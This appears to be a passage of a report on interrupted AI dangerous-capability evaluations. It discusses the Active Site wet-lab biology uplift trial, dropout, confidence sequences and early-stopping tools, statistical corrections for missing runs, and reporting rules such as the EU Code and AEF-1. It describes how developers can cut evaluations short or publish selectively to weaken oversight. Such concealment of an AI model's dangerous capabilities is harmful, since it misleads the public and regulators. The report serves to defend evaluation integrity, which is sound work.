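The trial had enough participants to count as complete. It aimed to enrol 160 people to allow for dropout, but needed only about 150 for its planned power of 90%. This assumed completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so even the finished trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

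The trial did find signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis of all five tasks, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, according to Righetti's post for METR. Righetti considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since leading biology question sets can cost about as much. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

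### Half the participants or half the weeks

All 153 participants started together, so if the money had run out halfway, Active Site would have had four weeks of data on everyone rather than eight weeks of data on half of them. Active Site could have ended up with half the participants only if the money had run out during recruitment or if it had run two groups one after the other.

| | Full trial | Half the participants, eight weeks | All participants, four weeks |
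|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without | About 2 of 38 with AI, 2 or 3 of 38 without | Probably fewer than in the full trial |
| 95% interval for the difference (AI minus internet) | −10 to +7 points | About −14 to +12 points | Would describe success within four weeks |
| Succeeded in the cell task | 69% with AI, 55% without | The same on average | Less than half of either group |
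| Succeeded in the final task, measuring RNA | 10% with AI, 7% without | The same on average | No data, because the task had not yet opened |

Randomly losing half the participants would have cut the planned power from 90% to about 66%. In random samples of half of each group's actual results, the AI group does better about a quarter of the time and ties about as often. Active Site itself notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the main result.

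Half a trial would still have been informative about large effects. Its interval would have ruled out the 21.6-point advantage for AI that the planners had assumed and, by a smaller margin, the 15-point advantage that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted.

Stopping at week four would have measured only what novices can do in four weeks. The median time to succeed in the cell task was 31 days with AI and 45 days without, so at day 28 most people in both groups were still working on it. Participants also had to succeed in this task before trying to produce the virus. Hong and colleagues' results imply that the nine people who completed all three core tasks took about five weeks on average.

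A shorter study can make AI look either more or less useful. If AI only makes people faster, a four-week study may find a large difference in success that disappears once the slower group catches up. If AI mainly helps with the last and hardest steps, a four-week study may miss its effect. The AI group also became less convinced over time that AI was helping, so a survey early in the trial would have found more confidence in AI than one at the end.

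Stopping at week four would also have changed which AI models were tested. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, six weeks into the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 eleven days later. The results of a four-week trial would have been easier to interpret, but they would have covered only the older models available at the start.

A trial that stops early could still show how far people had got if it recorded intermediate steps, but not how many would eventually have finished. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 study, argues that researchers should measure success at several points in a procedure, instead of only testing whether AI helped overall. In the Active Site trial, the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 recorded steps.

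### When one group loses more people

Dropout hardly affected the main result of the Active Site trial. Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 in the internet group left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as not having completed the core tasks. Nine of the remaining 128 participants (7%) completed those tasks. At that rate, the 25 dropouts would have added about two completions.

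The choice of whom to count mattered more in the cell task. The AI group led by 13.6 points among all participants, which was not statistically significant, and by 17.2 points among the 128 with good attendance, which was significant. The result for all participants is the safer basis for a conclusion because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact.

Larger differences in dropout can reverse a result. Suppose each group has 100 people, 20 of whom would succeed, so AI makes no difference. In the group without AI, 40 of the people who would fail give up and leave. Among those who remain, the success rate is 20% with AI and 33% without, which makes AI look like a hindrance. Counting the dropouts as failures gives the correct 20% for both groups. But if ten of the 40 dropouts would have succeeded, counting them all as failures would give 10% without AI and make AI look helpful.

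Running out of money could produce this kind of dropout. Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. If a shortfall had forced it to cancel the bonus, people who were making little progress might have left first, and the group without AI might have had more of them.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment on how employees work with AI in which dropout was severely unequal. In one task, 93 of 97 pairs in the comparison group produced a document, but only 71 of 97 did in the group using the method under test. The researchers used trimming bounds, published by the economist David Lee in 2009, which here means removing 22 of the 93 comparison results so that both groups have 71. Removing the 22 best results gives one limit for the effect, and removing the 22 worst gives the other.

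The true effect on pairs who would have produced a document in either group should lie between these limits, apart from chance. The method assumes that the intervention stopped some pairs from producing a document but didn't cause any others to produce one. With dropout this unequal, the limits may be too far apart to be useful, which would reflect how little the data can show.

A smaller imbalance in dropout can be manageable. In one experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 7.9% of the comparison group dropped out after random assignment, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% of two groups that received warnings about AI. Leaving out the group with the highest dropout hardly changed the combined result. The comparison could be unfair even with equal dropout rates, since the strongest participants might leave one group and the weakest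 the other.

### A finished study of an old model or an unfinished study of a new one

By the time a study appears, companies may have replaced the models it tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence only about the combination of model, users and tasks it tested. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that researchers should treat results as specific to one version of the product and update them by repeating the study.

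An old study can still provide a baseline. Before the Active Site trial, experts disagreed about how well novices would do without AI. The internet group's results will remain useful for comparison with later trials, at least until ordinary internet use changes too much. The trial also tested whether high scores on biology questions translate into practical help, and the answer surprised many experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged after forecasters saw the results. The forecasters also saw each other's forecasts, so the trial's results may not explain all of the convergence.

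How well a result carries over to newer models depends on what the study found. If an old model clearly helps novices do something dangerous, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably does too, but if the old model didn't help much, the new one still might. The Active Site trial is therefore poor evidence that late-2026 models are safe, even though it finished on schedule.

An unfinished study of a current model is more useful for a release decision if it lost participants at random and still found a large effect. A study cut short at four weeks is harder to use, because a real attacker could keep going.

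Righetti suggests running an in-depth trial about every six months to check the faster tests that companies use for each release. Some results will then arrive after the model is public, which is tolerable if the company can still tighten its safeguards and the risk in the meantime is low. But if anyone can download the model, the company can't take it back, so even a well-run trial is of little use when it finishes six months late.

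## Can an evaluation be designed to survive interruption, or corrected afterwards?

Evaluators can prepare for an interruption by running tasks in random order and using confidence intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops, even if the stop was related to the results. These intervals are somewhat wider than standard ones. Corrections made afterwards are weaker because they rely on assumptions about the missing data that evaluators usually can't check, and no method can replace elicitation that never took place.

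### Random order

Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks, 25 in each of four subject areas, and the model attempts each task once. As in section 3, a failure means the model does the dangerous thing the evaluator is looking for. The model would fail on one task in each of the first two areas, two in the third and 16 in the fourth, or 20 in all. If the evaluator works through the areas in turn and access ends after 60 runs, the model will have attempted only ten tasks from the third area and none from the fourth. The results will show about three failures, a rate of 5% instead of 20%.

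If the 100 tasks are run in random order, any 60 of them are equally likely to be the ones completed, and those 60 include 12 failures on average. Interleaving the areas is better still. The evaluator runs tasks in blocks of four, with one chosen at random from each area, so 60 runs always include 15 from each. With a simple shuffle, the number from the fourth area would usually be between 11 and 19. In this example, interleaving cuts the standard error of the failure rate from 3.3 percentage points to 2.6.

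Repeated attempts should also be run in rounds, with every task attempted once before any task is attempted again. If the plan is ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, this order will have covered all 40 tasks at least twice after 100 runs, whereas finishing each task before starting the next will have covered only ten.

Running tasks in random order has practical drawbacks. Switching between subject areas can take time because each may need its own test computers or experts. Evaluators who like to check their software on easy tasks first need separate practice tasks. Slow tasks can still be missing from the results even if the evaluator starts tasks in random order, as described in section 6. Finishing each block before starting the next prevents this, but wastes access time while evaluators wait for the slowest run.

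Some evaluators may run tasks in a fixed order without having thought about it. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing framework, can shuffle tasks but doesn't by default (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*).

Asking the most informative questions first is not always better than asking them in random order. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' answers to predict how a new model would do on each question, and chose questions based on those predictions. To avoid biasing the estimate, they gave more weight to results from questions they had been unlikely to choose. Random selection sometimes did better. The prediction-based rules performed worse when the predictions were poor or when some questions had almost no chance of being chosen.

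### Intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops

Random order is enough if the stop is independent of the results. If someone watches the results and picks the moment to stop, an ordinary 95% interval can miss the true value more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence avoids this. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) define it in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* as a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The interval at the stopping point therefore has at least the same chance of containing it, even if someone chose that point after seeing the results.

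Adapted to yes-or-no scores, one of their formulas gives the following interval for a success rate of p after t runs:

p ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α))/t)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and α is 0.05 for a 95% confidence sequence. If a model succeeds in half of 400 runs, the interval is about 40% to 60%, compared with 45% to 55% for an ordinary interval. Howard and colleagues also give more complicated methods that keep the intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones. With those methods, an evaluator could still need almost four times as many runs to get an interval of ordinary width.

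This formula is a poor choice for rare failures because it allows for as much random variation as a 50% failure rate would produce. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes a better method for a fixed list of tasks run in random order. For 100 tasks, the evaluator starts by treating every possible total of failures, from 0 to 100, as equally likely. After each run, the evaluator updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule and rules out any total whose probability has fallen to a twentieth or less of its starting value.

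The chance that this range ever excludes the true total is at most 5%, even if the starting probabilities were badly wrong. The range shrinks to a single number once all 100 runs are complete. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes methods like this, which are valid for any number of runs, from "asymptotic" versions, which rely on large-sample approximations. An evaluation with 60 runs should use the first kind.

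Howard and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even if the stopping time depends on results the evaluator hasn't seen. In section 4, a developer ended access at the first failure, before the evaluator had recorded it, so the record showed 24 runs without a failure. For that record, a similar confidence sequence for an unlimited supply of tasks would give an upper bound of about 23% on the failure rate, well above the true rate of 4%. The estimate would still be 0%, because a confidence sequence corrects only the interval.

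It also can't help if someone removes failures from the record or withholds whole evaluations. Suppose a developer commissions 100 evaluations and five of the intervals miss the true value, as expected. If the developer publishes only ten of the reports, including those five, half of the published intervals will miss the true value.

A different problem arises when evaluators change their elicitation methods during the evaluation. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of the first 30 runs and, after the evaluators improve its tools, in 60% of the next 30. Howard and colleagues allow for a success rate that changes over time, but their interval then describes the average so far, which is 45% here. Even the 60% figure may underestimate what a skilled user could get from the model (section 6).

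An evaluation that might be interrupted also has to account for related runs. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI models understand price charts, was designed to allow for interruptions. It notes that evaluators who pay per query routinely stop early because of budget limits, interim results or a provider retiring the model. Its method counts each group of related questions as one observation, because shuffling related questions doesn't make them independent. An evaluator who makes ten attempts at each task should likewise count the ten attempts at a task as one observation.

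### Stopping once the result is precise enough

An evaluator can also reduce the risk of interruption by needing fewer runs. Pilditch describes optstop, the AI Security Institute tool from section 1, which uses a Bayesian model that shares information across tasks of the same kind. It calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that has a 97% probability of containing the true score if the model is right. By default, it stops testing when this interval is less than 5 points wide. It can stop repeating a single task or end a whole group of tasks.

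Pilditch tested the tool on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 2,000 planned runs. All the runs went ahead while the tool recorded when it would have stopped, so the shortened and full results came from the same data. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. It changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 points at most.

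In a stricter task-by-task comparison, the shortened and full results were equivalent in six of the nine cases, and the other three were inconclusive. The average difference across all nine was almost zero, which Pilditch takes as settling the inconclusive cases. This is good evidence that early stopping doesn't shift scores in general, but weaker evidence about each inconclusive case, because the confidence in the pooled result comes from the other six. Two of the three inconclusive cases used yes-or-no scores, which are common in safety tests. Both counted as equivalent when the allowed difference was 5 points instead of 2.

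The greatest danger for a safety evaluation is stopping before a rare success appears. To guard against this, the tool treats the interval as five times as wide and keeps testing if the estimated success rate is below 1%. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.65%, testing without this safeguard stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But the simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, and an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it at the default limit of 1%.

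The method also assumes that tasks come in random order and that the model doesn't change during testing. Its intervals can be too narrow. In another simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch acknowledges that the tool guarantees the width of an interval rather than how often it contains the true value. A confidence sequence guarantees an error rate but doesn't control how wide the interval will be when someone stops the test.

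A rule like this differs from an outside interruption because it is written down in advance and depends only on recorded results, so anyone can simulate how it would perform for a weak model or a strong one. That isn't possible for a budget cut whose causes are partly unknown, and the cut may come while the interval is still far too wide. An evaluator who loses access after 60 runs can't claim afterwards that 60 was enough unless a rule set beforehand would have stopped there.

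Planned stopping still gives some protection against interruptions. In the three cases with yes-or-no scores, the tool needed only 16% to 41% of the planned runs, so losing access after 60% of them would have made no difference. Those evaluations were large, however, and one with 100 planned runs has a much smaller margin.

### Predicting how unfinished runs would end

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead saves money within each run. It monitors an AI agent as it works and ends the run once the outcome looks clear. Two predictors, one for success and one for failure (here meaning not completing the task), learn from earlier agents' runs on the same test. One warning sign is an agent that keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error message.

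The system was tested on more than 21,000 recorded runs from three public benchmarks, always predicting outcomes for an agent it had not learned from. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, it ended about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of those outcomes correctly. This saved 26% of the agents' steps and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average.

The same approach could fill in some of the unfinished runs in section 6, but it needs a large record of earlier runs on the same test, which a new or confidential test won't have. It is also less reliable when the agent's scaffold is new to it. In that case, only 69% of its predicted successes on TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, were correct.

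Predicted failures were more reliable, and 89% to 97% of them were correct at the recommended settings. For two of the three tests, Shi and colleagues therefore ranked agents using only predicted failures. This can only lower an agent's score, because it sometimes counts a run as a failure when it would have succeeded. In one TerminalBench comparison, three leading agents lost between 1.2 and 4.6 points. Such losses hardly matter for a ranking, but in a test of dangerous abilities the lost successes may be the most important results.

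*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests whether the confidence of this kind of predictor matches its accuracy on a new model. Cao applied each predictor to two models that were not in its training data. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models' errors typically differed by about 2 points for predicted successes and 4 for predicted failures, both below the 5-point threshold that Cao had set in advance as a sign of a general problem.

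Two large errors remained after every check. The predictor was overconfident by about 14 points when it predicted that GPT-5 mini would succeed, and by about 11 points when it predicted that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. The TerminalBench results confirmed neither error, because the predictor was never confident enough there to predict a success for GPT-5 mini, and the result for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain.

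The second error is more worrying for safety because it means treating a strong model's runs as failures too readily. The predictor's average accuracy doesn't show when this happens. Cao recommends checking the predictor on each new system before relying on it. An evaluator could do this by letting a random sample of runs finish, but only while they still have access.

### Correcting a result from 60 of 100 runs

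Now suppose an evaluator planned one run on each of 100 tasks, lost access after 60, and saw three failures.

**Worst-case bounds.** As with the unfinished runs in section 6, the failure rate is lowest if none of the 40 missing runs would have failed and highest if all of them would have. The rate for the planned sample is therefore between 3% and 43%, whatever the reason for the stop, provided the 60 recorded results are correct. This range can be enough for a company that adds safeguards at 2% to do so immediately, but it is almost no help to one with a threshold of 10%.

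If the tasks were in random order, the estimate is 5% and the range is much narrower. If the reason for stopping was unrelated to the results, the 95% interval for the planned sample is 3% to 10%. If someone may have stopped the evaluation because of the results, the method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas gives 3% to 14%. The evaluator can calculate this last range even if they didn't plan for an interruption, as long as the order was random and the starting probabilities weren't chosen to suit the results.

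These ranges describe the 100 planned tasks. For all tasks of that kind, the range is about 1% to 14% if the stop was independent and 0.3% to 20% if it may not have been. All of these ranges are valid only if the tasks were run in random order. In the example with four subject areas, the evaluator also saw about three failures in 60 runs, but the true total was 20.

**Reweighting.** If the order wasn't random, the evaluator may be able to correct for the kinds of task that are missing. Suppose the plan had 50 short tasks and 50 long ones. The evaluator completed 45 short tasks with one failure and 15 long ones with two failures. Giving both kinds equal weight, as in the plan, produces

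0.5 × 1/45 + 0.5 × 2/15 = 0.078, or 7.8%.

The unweighted figure of 5% was too low because long tasks were underrepresented and failed more often. The weighted estimate assumes that the 15 completed long tasks resemble the 35 missing ones. It is also less precise because it depends heavily on those 15 runs. If the evaluator had completed no long tasks, weighting could not have corrected the estimate.

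**Multiple imputation** fills in the missing results many times and measures how much the answer varies. In each round, the evaluator draws a failure rate that is compatible with the 60 completed runs and uses it to simulate the other 40. If the missing runs resemble the completed ones, about 95% of the simulated totals will be between 3 and 10 failures. This is the same range as before, because imputation adds no information about the missing runs.

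Imputation is more useful for asking what would happen if the missing runs were different. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* does this for a health survey in which some participants' HIV status was unknown. It adds a fixed amount, delta, to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds for missing cases) = ln(odds for observed cases) + delta.

The odds of failure are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing, so a delta of 0.69 doubles them. In the 60-run example, this gives:

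| Odds of failure in the missing runs | Failure rate in the missing runs | Estimate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the completed runs | 5% | 5% |
| Twice as high | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Four times as high | 17% | 10% |
| Ten times as high | 34% | 17% |

A tipping-point analysis looks for the delta at which the conclusion changes. According to *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, it shows how wrong the usual assumption about missing data would have to be to change the conclusion. If the company's threshold is 10%, the estimate reaches it when the missing runs have about four times the odds of failure. That would be surprising if the order was random and a grant had run out, but quite plausible if the missing tasks were the longest and hardest.

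The data can't show which delta is right, so the evaluator has to argue for a plausible range. Medical researchers often don't do this. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* found that only two of the nine trials that had used a delta gave any justification for their choice.

**Adjusting for a known stopping rule.** Suppose the evaluator knows that a manager checked the score after 60 runs and would stop the evaluation if there were five failures or fewer. Evaluations stopped under this rule have fewer failures than average. If this one stopped with three failures, one correction is to find the failure rate at which stopped evaluations would average three failures, which is 5.8%.

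The corrected estimate depends heavily on the exact stopping rule. If the manager would have stopped at four failures or fewer, it is 7.9%. If the limit was three, the correction gives no useful estimate, because stopped evaluations would never have more than three failures and their average could reach three only if the model failed every time. An evaluator who has to guess the manager's limit could therefore get almost any estimate.

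This correction applies only to evaluations that stopped at that point, while other corrections aim to be right on average over all evaluations (section 4). Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, found that different corrections can give similar answers on average but noticeably different ones for a particular trial. They recommend choosing the method before the trial begins, so that researchers can't pick the answer they like best.

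They also point out that the bias can spread to outcomes correlated with the one that triggered the stop. If a manager ends testing because a model's hacking score is low, its programming score from the same runs will probably be too low as well.

**Bayesian shrinkage** pulls an estimate towards what is typical of similar models, because a small sample can give an extreme estimate by chance. The evaluator might count the results from earlier models as 50 extra runs. If one of those 50 had failed, the estimate would fall from 3/60, or 5%, to 4/110, or 3.6%. If five had failed, it would rise to 8/110, or 7.3%.

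Shrinkage reduces the average error if the new model is similar to the earlier ones. But evaluators test new models largely because they may be more dangerous, and if they are, shrinkage pulls the estimate in the wrong direction. It also doesn't correct for a stop that depended on information missing from the data (section 4). For a decision about safeguards, the worst-case bounds and the tipping point are usually more useful, because they show how much the conclusion depends on assumptions.

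### Finishing the evaluation later

Running the missing 40 tasks is better than any correction. The evaluator should continue in the original random order and finish the evaluation whatever the first results were. Resuming only the evaluations with alarming first results would leave uncorrected the scores that were low by chance, as in section 4's two-batch example. A confidence sequence needs no adjustment for the later tasks, since it never required the number of tasks to be fixed in advance.

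The 100 runs can be combined only if the model and the test setup stayed the same. During the interruption, the developer may have updated the model or its safeguards, and the evaluators may have improved their scaffold. The tasks may also have leaked into the model's training data. Suppose the original model failed in 5% of runs and an updated one fails in 15%. Combining three failures in 60 runs with six in 40 gives a failure rate of 9%, which is wrong for both versions.

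The results may not reveal such a change. Even if the failure rate were 5% in one part and 15% in the other, a standard test would miss the difference more often than not. The evaluator can check by repeating some tasks that the model originally completed about half the time. Each of these runs is about five times as informative about a small change in the odds of success as a run of a task that the model fails 5% of the time. This check could still miss a change that affects only dangerous requests, such as a new safeguard.

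Another warning sign, which Howard and colleagues mention, is that the intervals in a confidence sequence stop overlapping. This probably means the underlying rate has changed. The evaluator should then report the results from before and after the change separately, and base any release decision on the version that people will use.

Researchers can also pool unfinished evaluations by different organisations, if they tested the same version in comparable ways. Including evaluations that stopped early is probably better than leaving them out. Robertson and colleagues cite medical research that found substantial bias from excluding trials that stopped early and little from including them, although other researchers disagree. The pooled figure should be calculated from all the runs together rather than by averaging the reports, for the reasons in section 4.

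### Which method suits which problem

| Problem | Method | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing may end at any time | Random, interleaved order | The model and elicitation stay the same | Slow tasks may still be missing |
| Someone may stop because of the results | Confidence sequence | Random order and a complete record up to the stop | The estimate may still be biased, and the interval is wider |
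| Access is too short for every planned run | Planned stopping with optstop | Random order and a suitable statistical model | Rare successes may not have appeared yet |
| Agent runs are unfinished | Outcome prediction with EarlyEval | The new agent behaves like earlier ones | Predictions may be wrong for particular models |
| Nothing is known about the missing runs | Worst-case bounds | The recorded results are correct | The range is often too wide for a decision |
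| Some kinds of task are underrepresented | Reweighting | Completed tasks of each kind resemble the missing ones | It can't help with kinds that have no completed runs |
| Missing runs may differ from completed ones | Multiple imputation with a tipping point | The evaluator can judge which differences are plausible | The data can't confirm that judgement |
| The stop followed a known rule | Adjusted estimate | The evaluator knows the exact rule | A small change in the rule can change the answer |
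| There are too few runs for a stable estimate | Bayesian shrinkage | The new model resembles earlier ones | It can hide a sudden increase in danger |
| Testing resumes later | Pooling the runs | The model and test setup have not changed | Small changes are hard to detect |

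## What should be reported, and what rules would protect an evaluation from being cut short?

Evaluators whose work stops early should report how much of their plan they completed, who ended the work and what that person already knew about the results. This helps readers interpret an interrupted evaluation but doesn't prevent interruptions. Two standards suggest at least 20 business days for many tests of new models, but no law requires developers to allow that long. Stronger protections are possible, though each has a drawback and most work only if developers agree to them.

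### What CONSORT asks of a trial that ended early

CONSORT 2025 lists 30 items that the report of a randomised trial should cover, including why the trial ended or stopped. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that investigators also disclose any factors outside the trial that affected the decision to stop, say who made it, and describe the funder's part in both the discussions and the decision.

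Other items on the list help readers judge whether the results could have influenced the decision. They cover the planned sample size, the dates of recruitment and follow-up, any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, and important changes after the trial began. The commentary opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's remark that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

Journals can reject a paper that ignores the list, and trial reports tend to be better in journals that endorse CONSORT. A developer's system card has no outside editor, so an evaluator who wants the same information published would have to write that into the access agreement before testing starts, when the developer has no results to worry about yet.

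### A checklist for AI evaluations

AI evaluators already have some reporting rules to build on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to disclose what their evaluations test, how they ran them and how the results informed their decisions. In its published principles, SecureBio promises to disclose its access window for each assessment and, if the window was too short, how that likely affected its judgement of the risk.

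The checklist below adapts CONSORT's questions and illustrates them with a fictional evaluation. An evaluator has ten business days to test an unreleased model's hacking ability. The evaluator plans to run the model once on each of 120 short tasks, then once on each of 80 long tasks, and then to red-team it. The developer ends the evaluator's access after six days.

| What to report | Fictional example | Why readers need it |
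|---|---|---|
| Planned and completed runs | 90 of 120 short tasks, none of 80 long tasks | To see how much evidence is missing |
| Planned and actual access dates | Planned for 1–12 June, ended on 8 June | To tell a curtailed evaluation from a compressed one |
| Model version | Checkpoint B, although the developer released checkpoint C | To know whether the results apply to the public model |
| Tests dropped, and the planned order | Short tasks in random order, then long tasks and red teaming, which never began | To judge whether the completed runs represent the rest |
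| Who had seen interim results | The developer's safety and product managers, from 5 June | To judge whether the stop could depend on the results |
| Who decided to stop, and why | The product manager, because the developer had moved the release from 15 to 10 June | To identify outside factors and the person responsible |
| Who paid, and their part in the decision | A foundation paid the staff and had no part; the developer supplied free computing power | To see whether a funder influenced the stop |
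| Conclusions withdrawn | Whether the model can attack a whole network without help | To avoid assuming that the evaluator answered every planned question |

A withdrawn conclusion is one that the evaluator planned to reach but can no longer support. Apollo Research's decision not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is a similar case (section 2). Evaluators can easily leave withdrawn conclusions out of a report because there is no number to include.

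Suppose the model failed all 90 short tasks. The developer might announce:

> An independent evaluator tested our model before release and found no dangerous capability.

Most readers would assume that the evaluator had finished testing the released model and had looked for every important danger. An accurate summary would be:

> An independent evaluator tested an earlier version of this model for six of the ten planned business days. The model attempted 90 of the 120 planned short hacking tasks and succeeded in none. Its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 8%. The evaluator ran none of the 80 long tasks and did no red teaming, so it draws no conclusion about whether the model can attack a whole network without help. Our product manager, who had seen the interim results, ended access because we had brought the release forward.

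The person who ended access had seen a reassuring score, so the summary uses a confidence sequence (section 8), which gives an upper bound of 8.0%. If the stop had been independent of the results, the upper bound would have been 3.3%.

The accurate summary is much longer, and a journalist or busy executive may want a single sentence, which could be "An earlier version failed 90 short hacking tests, but the evaluator could not run the longer tests that matter most." This sentence doesn't give the developer a reassuring headline, which is a reason for the evaluator to publish its own summary instead of relying on the developer's.

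Most of the checklist consists of dates, counts and job titles, so reporting it should do little to reveal trade secrets or help attackers, which are objections developers may raise. For example, the evaluator can disclose that it dropped 80 long tasks without describing any of them. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for removal before publication, but they can't have a result removed because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio removes anything, it says whether this materially affects its conclusions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication from ISED, recommends maximum transparency as the default.

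### Twenty business days in the EU Code and AEF-1

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. Under Appendix 3.4, developers should give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The right length depends on the risk and the method, but the appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that is appropriate for most.

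The appendix also recommends enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. These resources matter as much as the number of days, because an evaluator with 20 days and a low token cap would still underestimate many models (section 6).

Under Appendix 3.5, developers should use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, and give the evaluators adequate time and access. Developers are exempt from using outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early enough but can't find a qualified evaluator. An approaching release date does not exempt them. Developers who can't find an evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

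Under the same appendix, developers may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission if doing so would undermine the evaluation. This could prevent some evaluations from being stopped because of their results.

The AI Evaluator Forum wrote the other standard, AEF-1. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and RAND among the Forum's eight founding members and reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. As quoted by miclchen, AEF-1 describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". The figure may come from the EU Code, which was published first, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence that 20 days is the right number.

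Neither standard strictly binds a developer to 20 days. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. A developer that signed the Code and allowed only four days would presumably have to argue that four days was appropriate for the risk and method.

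AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for evaluators, so it has even less power over developers. Its main effect so far may be on disclosure. SecureBio couldn't make OpenAI provide 20 days for Astra, or even the agreed five, but its AEF-1 disclosure made the shortfall public.

Practice falls well short of both standards (section 2). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, which is too short to fit twenty business days.

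Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, and they propose three levels. Minor updates might need only query access and some basic information. Large jumps in ability would need partial access to the model's inner workings and substantial information about it, and the largest jumps would need full access. A similar scale for time would make more sense than 20 days for everything, which is generous for an automated question set and far too short for most human uplift studies.

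### The companies' pledge of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to monitor their models and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of each company's board is to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

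Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also planned to appoint someone to oversee the agreement.

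The accord is still a political change, because Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had, as Eastland recalls, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". But the accord would not have given SecureBio its fifth day with Astra, because the companies didn't promise evaluators any minimum time or guaranteed access. The external auditor checks whether a company's controls work, rather than measuring what a model can do. An auditor could find that a company follows its testing procedure even if that procedure gives outside evaluators only four days.

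If companies choose their own auditors, those auditors may have conflicts of interest. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools.

The board committee could help prevent early stops if a company required anyone who ends an evaluation early to tell the committee why, and whether they had seen the results. The accord doesn't require this, but a company could adopt the rule without waiting for a law.

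### Registering plans and disclosing withdrawals

Evaluators could register their plans before access begins, as medical researchers do. The entry would list the planned runs, their order, the access dates and any rule for stopping. Readers could then see that an evaluation had been interrupted, though registration wouldn't prevent the interruption. Manifund's *PRML*, a small project seeking funding, would have evaluators commit to nine details before a run, so they can prove they didn't choose the pass mark after seeing the score. Its proposer notes that AI evaluation has no widely adopted system for this.

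The main objection to a public plan is that it might reveal an unreleased model or help a developer train its model for the test. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of the plan. Readers can't reconstruct the plan from the code, but if the evaluator publishes the plan later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

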